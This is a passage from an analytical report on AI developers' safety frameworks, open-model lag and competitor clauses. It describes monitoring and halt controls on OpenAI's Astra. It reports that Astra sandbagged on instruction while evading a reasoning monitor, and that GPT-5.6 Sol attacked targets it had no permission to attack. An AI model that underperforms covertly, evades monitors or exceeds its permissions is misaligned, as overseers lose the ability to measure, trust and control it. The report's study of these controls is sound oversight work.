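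R1 probably had more effect on OpenAI's policy towards open models. At the end of January, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open models. In July he postponed the release of gpt-oss for further safety tests, saying that OpenAI could not pull the weights back once they were out, and the company released it that August. Competition from an open model may have pushed OpenAI towards a riskier kind of release, but OpenAI also tested more carefully because the release could not be undone.

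The commercial threat was smaller in 2025 than the stock market's reaction suggested. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think this changed in the summer of 2026 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models that can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. AISI's cost figures show why customers might switch. A long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are list prices, and DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the attack.

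### How far behind open models are

A common way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to count the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that has just matched it. The estimates vary with the test used to compare the models.

| Measure | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | Leading models, as of October 2025 | 3 months on average |
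| Epoch AI, general capability | Leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, cyber | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber | GLM-5.3, reported October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI found that the gap had widened slightly on general capability, while AISI found that it had narrowed on cyber tasks. The later cyber figure in Epoch's *Open-weight models* is at the top of AISI's range, but this does not show that the gap has grown again, because the two organisations used different tests.

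Open models can be further behind closed ones than a four-month lag suggests. Epoch AI puts the average gap between them in 2026 at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart. Scores rise in jumps, so an open model can match a closed model that is four months old and still be far behind the newest.

AISI's short tasks test single skills, such as finding a flaw in a program, and each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The long attacks are more realistic. In one, a model must complete 32 steps across a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them and its simulated networks have no defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their real lag may be slightly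 shorter. The models' own safeguards barely slowed the testers down.

According to the newsletter Interconnects AI, standard tests usually run models in a simple set-up, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. A lag measured this way may differ from the one customers or attackers find in practice.

### What the lag does to a safeguard

Suppose a closed developer releases a model that is very good at finding security flaws and blocks attackers from using that ability. Even a block that never fails only works until an open model catches up. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, because defenders can use the closed model to find and fix their own weaknesses first. The table shows whether defenders would finish in time if they began on the day of the closed release.

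| Open model catches up after | Defender needs 3 months | Defender needs 6 months | Defender needs 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Ready 1 month early | Exposed for 2 months | Exposed for 5 months |
| 7 months | Ready 4 months early | Ready 1 month early | Exposed for 2 months |
| 10 months | Ready 7 months early | Ready 4 months early | Ready 1 month early |

A bank with a large security team might be in the first column, and a small hospital with old equipment in the last. The hospital is just ready in time when the lag is ten months, but is exposed for two months when the lag shrinks to seven. The bank is safe in both cases.

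Delaying the closed model's public release does not necessarily give defenders more time. Suppose its developer gives defenders access in January but makes everyone else wait until April. If an open developer working independently catches up in May, defenders have four months either way. The delay only prevents three months of attempts to bypass the closed model's safeguards.

The delay helps more if the open developer depends on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, because that developer then cannot begin until April. If it needs four months, its model arrives in August, and the defenders have seven months. Zuckerberg has defended distillation, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*, so a closed developer that wanted this extra time would have to stop others from collecting its model's answers.

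In April 2026, AISI found some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had measured, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models trailed by four to seven months, they would reach the same level between August and November. AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. They probably had not done so by mid-October. GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, had been released by 21 August. If Epoch counted its lag of six to seven months back from that release, GLM-5.3 had only reached the level of closed models from early in the year.

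Safeguards on closed models remain useful after open models catch up with older closed models, because they still cover the newest and most dangerous abilities. Defenders will also have moved on to better models by then. However, each time an open model catches up, the closed developer's restrictions on its older model prevent less harm but still turn away customers like Hugging Face.

An average lag also hides how much can depend on one company. Suppose four developers reach a dangerous capability three, four, eight and nine months after the leader, and only those at four and eight months are willing to publish their weights. Everyone then has the capability after four months. If the earlier of the two decides not to publish, the world gets four more months to prepare. If the later one were only two weeks behind, the world would get just two more weeks. This is why some developers argue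 that they should answer only for the marginal risk, the danger their own release adds to what others have already made available.

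## How do the companies' own frameworks decide whether a model may be released?

A developer that wants to be held responsible only for the marginal risk of its model needs a way to judge how dangerous that model is. Most frontier developers have published safety frameworks for this, and the frameworks follow the same basic steps. The company names a harm it wants to prevent, such as an attack with a biological weapon. It describes the ability that would make the harm much more likely, tests new models for that ability, and promises specific safeguards if a model has it. A named person or body then decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

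Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, calls such promises if-then commitments. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, it will not release the model until it can keep novices from getting that guidance. A company can make this promise long before it has such a model, when the promise is easy to keep. The promise may still fail if the threshold is too high, the test misses the ability, or the person in charge accepts weak safeguards.

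### OpenAI's thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest published by early December 2026. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a replacement was on its way. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In the meantime, it has described many of its new rules in blog posts.

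OpenAI currently tracks three categories of ability closely. To qualify, an ability must plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability. The harm must have been impossible with the tools of about 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

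| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction |
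| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

To decide whether a model reaches the High threshold for biology, OpenAI compares the model's help with what a novice could do using the tools of 2021. A model can therefore reach High even if rival models already offer the same help. OpenAI considers rivals' models later, when it judges how much protection its own model needs.

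Persuasion was GPT-4o's highest-graded risk in 2024, but OpenAI dropped it from version 2 of the framework. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that usage rules and wider social measures were a better response. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi was unconvinced, pointing out that the first version had set a Critical level for persuasion, at which a model could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document on the company's legal duties, does cover harmful manipulation and loss of control.

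### From test results to a decision

The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as AI agents that greatly extend what its models can do, even if only staff will use them. It also covers major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users would probably have fallen outside the framework, because it added none of the dangerous abilities OpenAI tracks.

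OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, using its most capable settings. Each test has an indicative threshold, a preset score indicating that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that had little time to study GPT-4o's results. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies.

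If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report describing how the harm could come about, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work, and what risk remains. The company has to consider malicious users and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues harmful ends without anyone asking it to. It can guard against malicious users through refusals, monitoring, and giving access only to people it trusts. It can address misalignment by presenting evidence that the model follows instructions, or by restricting what the model can access.

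The group then recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. That person also appoints the group's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it, so the board is the only body in this process that the chief executive doesn't control.

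Outside experts have a smaller role. OpenAI will bring in outside evaluators when it thinks a release needs deeper testing and suitable ones are available, and the advisory group may ask for independent opinions. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was also setting up a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, whose role would be advisory.

OpenAI's earlier rule set a firmer limit. It barred the release of any model graded above medium risk with safeguards in place. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's new willingness to release high-risk models after taking precautions, but the change is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI now grades a model's ability first and judges the safeguards separately. OpenAI says its old method of repeating the ability tests with safeguards in place was flawed, presumably because a model that refuses a standard test question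 may still answer a cleverer one. But the new rule requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI gives no number for how much risk may remain.

### How the tests graded Astra in biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the test scores behind the model's High grade for biological and chemical risk. All four tests for that grade are about laboratory work, because OpenAI believes practical laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack.

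| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, a cautious assumption because the model might have got some of those questions wrong. That assumption decided the result on the third test, where Astra refused a large share of the questions. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High, although it thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative.

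Astra scored below the threshold for Critical on all four tests. In one, it had to predict which changes to a virus shell would still let the shell package its contents. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, against a threshold of 0.6. OpenAI introduced the other three tests with Astra and calls their thresholds preliminary. It set them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. This method can produce reasonable thresholds, but an outsider has little basis for saying that 0.6 is a better threshold than 0.5.

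### What applies before release

For a model rated High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse mainly as a condition of release, but it requires stronger security against theft during development. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company, because such a model might be able to disable the systems that monitor it.

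At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework contains no such standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

By November 2026, OpenAI had divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and required a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies most on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how the model will behave. Once employees use the model for practical work, it has wider access, so its alignment matters more. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI can now stop a research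 model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These reviews partly answer the Future of Life Institute's complaint that OpenAI assessed the risks of internal use only after staff were using a model widely. OpenAI writes that the advisory group "may" review its decisions at each stage, so it is somewhat unclear how often the group does so.

### Meta's framework

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and has since revised it. The first version began with catastrophic outcomes and worked backwards to the abilities that could cause them. One outcome was an automated cyberattack that took over a whole company network protected to good industry standards. Another was the spread of known biological or chemical weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, Meta described threat scenarios that set out the steps an attacker would have to complete, and asked how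 much a model would help.

| Risk level | Meta's test in the 2025 version | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model gives no significant help towards a threat scenario | Release |
| High | The model gives significant help but not enough to carry out a scenario | Internal research by a small group; no release until Meta reduces the risk to moderate |
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned deployment | No further development; access for a few experts only |

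OpenAI and Meta use the same risk labels to mean different things. OpenAI can release a model rated High, or even Critical, if it judges the safeguards sufficient. Meta had to reduce the risk to moderate before release. The rules may differ less in practice, because both companies take safeguards into account, Meta when it sets the risk level and OpenAI afterwards.

Meta's word "uniquely" lets the company consider what other tools can already do. If a new model could help a skilled attacker carry out a scenario, but a freely available model already gave the same help, the new model would not meet Meta's test for Critical. OpenAI could still rate it High or Critical. OpenAI nevertheless credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its own five criteria for choosing which risks to track.

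Meta's outcome-based approach suits a company that publishes weights, because it focuses on what attackers could do after the developer has lost control of the model. It also requires Meta to predict how people will combine the model with other tools. If a red team leaves out one useful tool, it may rate a dangerous model as moderate risk, and Meta would then be free to publish weights that it cannot recall.

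### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, and dropped its pledge to pause. The table describes the version of Anthropic's policy in force during 2025, which OpenAI cites as the parallel for its own two reports, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

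| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Named abilities in weapons development and AI research | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, with early-warning tests set below them |
| Safeguard | AI Safety Level standards, which combine limits on misuse with protection against theft | Security levels for the weights, and a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable |
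| Decision-maker | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Outside check | Advice from outside experts and a regular review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | Outside testers where Google considers them appropriate |
| Power to halt | The company would restrict or withdraw a model, or pause training, if it could not protect it in time | No general release until the governance body accepts the safety case |

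Anthropic also gave an oversight role to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect directors. Google DeepMind sets its alert below the threshold at which it considers a model dangerous, which should give the company time to prepare safeguards. At both companies, however, people inside the company decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

### Astra, from the first warning to release

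On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this conclusion on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. The company had already been tightening its controls since July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that attack.

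| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgement | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Astra might be Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training; kept many Astra workloads and its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | No new rating | Restarted the large training run |
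| 1 September | Critical, with sufficient safeguards | Announced a restricted release |
| 3 September | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology, below High in self-improvement | Began the release |

The new requirements included isolated test environments, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of every use in which Astra could act through software tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If an alert suggests a serious breach, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers.

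The Critical rating was based partly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, but it may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On this test, Astra did far better than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws.

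In tests led by experts, Astra also took control of a computer through a well-defended browser, and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" such systems, but the company has publicly described only a few. It appears to have chosen the stricter rating without waiting for proof on more targets.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then makes the case for releasing the model anyway. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prompts designed to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not be enough, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59 per cent of the time. If a separate filter caught a hypothetical 95 per cent of the answers that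 got through, the chance of at least one success would be about 4 per cent after ten attempts and about 35 per cent after a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows why OpenAI also needs to spot and ban persistent attackers.

To test for misalignment, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks alongside tempting targets that they had no permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of failures in these tests did not show the model would be reliable elsewhere.

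Another result in the card matters for the whole framework, because a capability test is reliable only if the model performs as well as it can. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such underperformance reliably if Astra attempted it. Astra was following instructions, and it did not hide its underperformance when it was told only that a monitor was watching. Still, a low score on a biology test will be less reassuring for the next model than it was for GPT-4o.

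The UK AI Security Institute also examined how easily people could monitor Astra. It found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra on longer tasks, and OpenAI released the model without those results.

The first release blocked advanced offensive work such as writing exploits. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that users could still ask for defensive help, such as reviewing code for flaws, and that trusted members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme would get wider access later. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model made for finding and exploiting flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that this model was also rated Critical. OpenAI said it had helped to develop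 working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. A Critical rating under the framework therefore limits who can use an ability but does not necessarily keep it inside the company.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard of protection. OpenAI paused the work that did not meet its new requirements and continued some of the work that did. If those requirements count as the missing standard, OpenAI followed the rule, since work resumed only where the standard was in place. If the standard had to appear in the framework itself, as OpenAI had said it expected in 2025, the company continued work without it.

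The order of events makes the second reading more troubling. OpenAI restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it formally rated Astra Critical. On 1 September it declared the safeguards sufficient while a new round of attacks on them was still under way. OpenAI may have had good evidence by then, but nobody outside the company could compare it with a standard written beforehand.

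GPT-5 had raised fewer difficulties a year earlier. In August 2025, OpenAI treated its reasoning version as High in biology, although it had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. A High rating required safeguards before release but did not require OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI had begun preparing those safeguards in June, when it said its models were approaching the threshold. It then released GPT-5 to all ChatGPT users with filters and monitoring for dangerous biology. OpenAI assumed the higher danger early in both cases, but it already had a description of the protection GPT-5 needed, while for Astra it had to work that out in less than four weeks.

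### What independent reviewers found

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, compared twelve developers' frameworks in December 2025. It used 65 criteria, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to assess how well each company identifies, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22 and Google DeepMind 20.

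A low score means that a company's written policy lacks things SaferAI expects, such as a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a systematic search for unknown dangers. The company might behave better or worse than its policy. SaferAI estimated that a company combining the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score only 52 per cent. Much of the gap between companies' scores and 100 per cent therefore comes from practices that no developer had adopted.

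The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. In its summer 2025 index, it gave Anthropic an overall C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D. Its 2026 grades for risk assessment alone put the first three level, with Meta behind them. The institute and SaferAI agree that Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead and that even they fall well short. They disagree about Google DeepMind, which SaferAI placed slightly below Meta, perhaps because SaferAI scored only the written frameworks.

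ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, examined version 2 by itself. The blog called it clearly better than its predecessor, especially because it took seriously the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But it found the safeguards against misalignment inadequate and objected that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that safeguards worked. Without a required level of confidence, it argued, the framework is not much of a commitment. Astra's release supports this criticism, since OpenAI reported a great deal of evidence about the safeguards but no level that the evidence had to reach.

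### The case for imperfect commitments

Karnofsky defended early, rough commitments in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He argued that developers could not wait for a mature science of AI risk, because dangerous abilities might arrive first. A company that writes down a threshold has to build tests for it and plan safeguards, and it learns from its mistakes while they still do little harm. Governments can later turn the practices that work into law. If-then commitments can also win support from people who disagree about how close the danger is, since someone who thinks a model will never help build a weapon loses little by promising what to do if one does.

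OpenAI's experience gives this argument some support. The company published its first framework in December 2023, when its models were far below the cyber threshold. When Astra approached that threshold, staff had a definition to test against and a reason to stop work within a day. Without the framework, they would have had to argue about what counted as dangerous while a valuable product was awaiting release.

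Karnofsky did not claim that voluntary promises would be enough. The main objection to them is that the company making the promises also applies them. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, chose the test scores that would indicate a model had reached them, ran most of the tests, judged the safeguards and stood to earn money from the release. It can also change the rules. Kumari notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still do much of their testing in-house, even as technology companies call for independent assessment.

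Outsiders can struggle to learn even who does this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, shortly before Astra's assessment. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

The objection is strongest where a framework leaves most to judgement. If a company promises to stop at a fixed score on an agreed test, outsiders can tell if it breaks the promise, although it might choose a poor test. Karnofsky's approach allows for a vague first version if the company then replaces the vague parts with rules that others can check. OpenAI had sixteen months to write its Critical standard between the publication of version 2 and the warning about Astra. It has since described its safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage, as an "aspirational north star".

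## What do the frameworks allow when a rival goes first?

A company that follows its own safety framework can lose customers to a rival that takes fewer precautions. OpenAI planned for this in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, which allows it to lower the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer produces a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only for the same category of risk, so a rival's weak safeguards against biological risks would not let OpenAI relax its rules on cyberattacks.

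OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only rivals that release such a model, but the framework itself also covers rivals that have developed one but not released it. In either case, OpenAI has to meet four conditions.

| What OpenAI must do | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|
| Rigorously confirm what the rival has done | What counts as confirmation, and who checks it |
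| Judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | How large a "meaningful" increase is |
| Publicly acknowledge the change | How soon, and in how much detail |
| Keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim | How to compare different kinds of safeguard |

OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but the minimum it sets could be very low. Suppose OpenAI normally blocked 99 per cent of harmful requests and a rival blocked 50 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 60 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. Preventing this would depend on the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. The clause also has no provision for restoring the old safeguards if the rival fixes or withdraws its model. Fortune reported criticism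 of the clause within a day of its publication.

OpenAI might find the clause hard to use. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI complains that it has to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Without knowing this, it can hardly confirm that a rival's safeguards are worse than its own. It could test how often a rival's released model refuses harmful requests, but it could not see how well the rival monitors its users or protects the model from theft.

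Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions through its ordinary procedure. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's release, without OpenAI invoking the clause. It is unclear whether OpenAI would then have to acknowledge the change publicly.

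The clause still appears to be in force, since OpenAI had apparently not replaced version 2 of the framework by early December 2026. The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's companion document on its legal duties, has no similar exception in its rules for accepting risk. If a model's remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must add safeguards before deploying it, whatever its rivals have done.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

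Anthropic's policy used to contain a firmer promise. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that earlier versions set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not provide them.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

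Anthropic's exemption goes further than OpenAI's, which applies only when a rival has been careless. Anthropic's promise to pause depends on how far ahead it is, so it has no duty to pause when a rival is close behind, even a careful one. Leads at the frontier are usually short, so Anthropic would rarely have to pause. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would have to pause at a time, and none would when the leaders were close together.

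Anthropic (2026) said that after more than two years it wanted to keep what had worked in the policy, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the new risk reports since April, and must approve the reviewers. These measures give outsiders more information about the danger but do not oblige Anthropic to stop.

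*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is a more personal defence of the change, written by someone at Anthropic who takes "significant responsibility" for it. The post describes the change as a move away from "hard commitments" and points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. But the post concedes that readers could easily have believed Anthropic had committed to pausing even if others did not, and accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

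Anthropic was also finding its thresholds harder to apply. Two weeks before version 3.0, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A promise to pause at a threshold is harder to keep, and easier to evade, when the company cannot be sure whether a model has reached it.

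In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it would "remain free to take measures such as pausing" even when the policy did not require them. In those cases, it could also choose to continue. It announced a training delay that November.

### Rivals in other frameworks

A framework can allow for rivals without a separate competitor clause. Meta's 2025 definition of Critical did this with the word "uniquely". If a rival had already released a similar model, Meta would not have to relax a rule or show that its safeguards were better than the rival's, because the definition already took other models into account.

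It is harder to say what Google DeepMind and xAI would do. Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments include explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. The people making those decisions could consider rivals' models whether or not the framework had a clause about competitors.

### The marginal-risk argument

All these provisions draw on the idea that a developer should be responsible only for the danger its own release adds. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument.

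Suppose a model with weak safeguards is already on sale and creates a 2 per cent chance of a serious attack each year. A second developer has a similar model that would create the same risk if it were the only one available. But most people who would misuse it can already use the first, so releasing it adds only 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk. Strict safeguards on the second model could prevent no more than that increase, and they would turn away some legitimate users.

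Now suppose five developers follow this reasoning one after another. Each has a rule against any release that adds more than 0.5 points.

| Developer | Yearly chance before release | Added by release | Yearly chance after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 2.2% |
| B | 2.2% | 0.2 points | 2.4% |
| C | 2.4% | 0.2 points | 2.6% |
| D | 2.6% | 0.2 points | 2.8% |
| E | 2.8% | 0.2 points | 3.0% |

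Every developer obeys its rule, but together the five releases add one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack, twice what any developer would have accepted from a single release. If the yearly chance then stays the same, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 26 per cent, compared with 18 per cent before the releases.

The argument also leaves no developer responsible for most of the risk. With six similar models available, withdrawing any one of them, including the original, lowers the yearly chance by only 0.2 points. The original model's developer can therefore now use the same argument to avoid improving its safeguards. If each model's developer is responsible only for that model's 0.2 points, the total is 1.2 of the 3 points, which leaves no one responsible for the other 1.8.

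A model's marginal risk can also change after its release. Suppose only the original model and A's are available, and the original developer then fixes its safeguards so well that its model adds almost no danger. A's model now accounts for nearly the whole 2 per cent, although A has changed nothing. A can respond by strengthening its safeguards if its model is closed, but it cannot recall published weights.

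Developers could avoid the build-up by measuring every release from the same starting point. If they agreed to add no more than 0.5 percentage points in total to the original 2 per cent, A and B could go ahead, but C would need better safeguards. OpenAI's condition refers to overall risk but does not fix a starting point, so the company could measure each change against a baseline that earlier releases had raised.

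Nobody can reliably measure a change of 0.2 points, either. Meta's study of whether Llama 3.1 helped cyberattackers was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and a small change in the yearly chance of a rare attack would be much harder to detect. The estimate would usually come from the company that wanted to release the model.

### When holding back helps a careless rival

The best argument for competitor clauses is that a careful developer may make the world more dangerous by falling behind. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are competing to build the next, more powerful model, and the chance of a catastrophe depends on which one leads. The numbers are again invented.

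| What the careful developer does | Chance that it leads | Risk if it leads | Risk if its rival leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its safeguards | 40% | 2% | 10% | 6.8% |
| Relaxes them a little | 60% | 4% | 10% | 6.4% |
| Relaxes them further | 60% | 6% | 10% | 7.6% |

Relaxing the safeguards a little lowers the overall risk because the careful developer is then more likely to stay ahead, but relaxing them further raises the risk, even though the developer is still safer than its rival. Staying more protective than the rival, as OpenAI's clause requires, is therefore not enough to justify relaxing the safeguards.

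The result also depends on how much speed the developer gains. If relaxing its safeguards a little raised its chance of leading only from 40 to 45 per cent, the overall risk would rise to 7.3 per cent. Large customers switch models slowly, so a few weeks of extra safety work may have little effect on who leads in the long run. A company that makes this argument should have to show that its safeguards are keeping it from leading.

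A conditional promise might also discourage rivals from cutting safety, because they would expect retaliation, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. OpenAI's clause could have this effect, because a rival can avoid triggering it by keeping good safeguards. Anthropic's condition gives rivals no such incentive, because keeping good safeguards does not restore Anthropic's promise to pause.

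### A promise that lapses under pressure

A company with a long lead can pause with little risk to its position, whether or not it has promised to. The promise matters most when pausing might make the company lose that position, which is when Anthropic's promise no longer applies. In the Armstrong model, the leader could safely take full precautions if the runner-up made a binding promise to stand aside. A promise that lapsed whenever the race was close would not give the leader that assurance.

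A clause like OpenAI's could also spread a mistake. If OpenAI wrongly concluded that a rival had poor safeguards and weakened its own, a third developer with a similar clause could correctly cite OpenAI's weakened safeguards as grounds for relaxing its own. An independent check before any company relaxed its safeguards would reduce this danger, but OpenAI's clause does not require one.

Unconditional promises have not lasted either. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and a company that can rewrite its policy does not need a special clause to drop a commitment. OpenAI's clause sets conditions in advance and requires the company to admit publicly that it is lowering its standards, which makes it easier to defend than a policy that looks unconditional until the company changes it. It would be a stronger commitment with a numerical limit and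 an outside judge.

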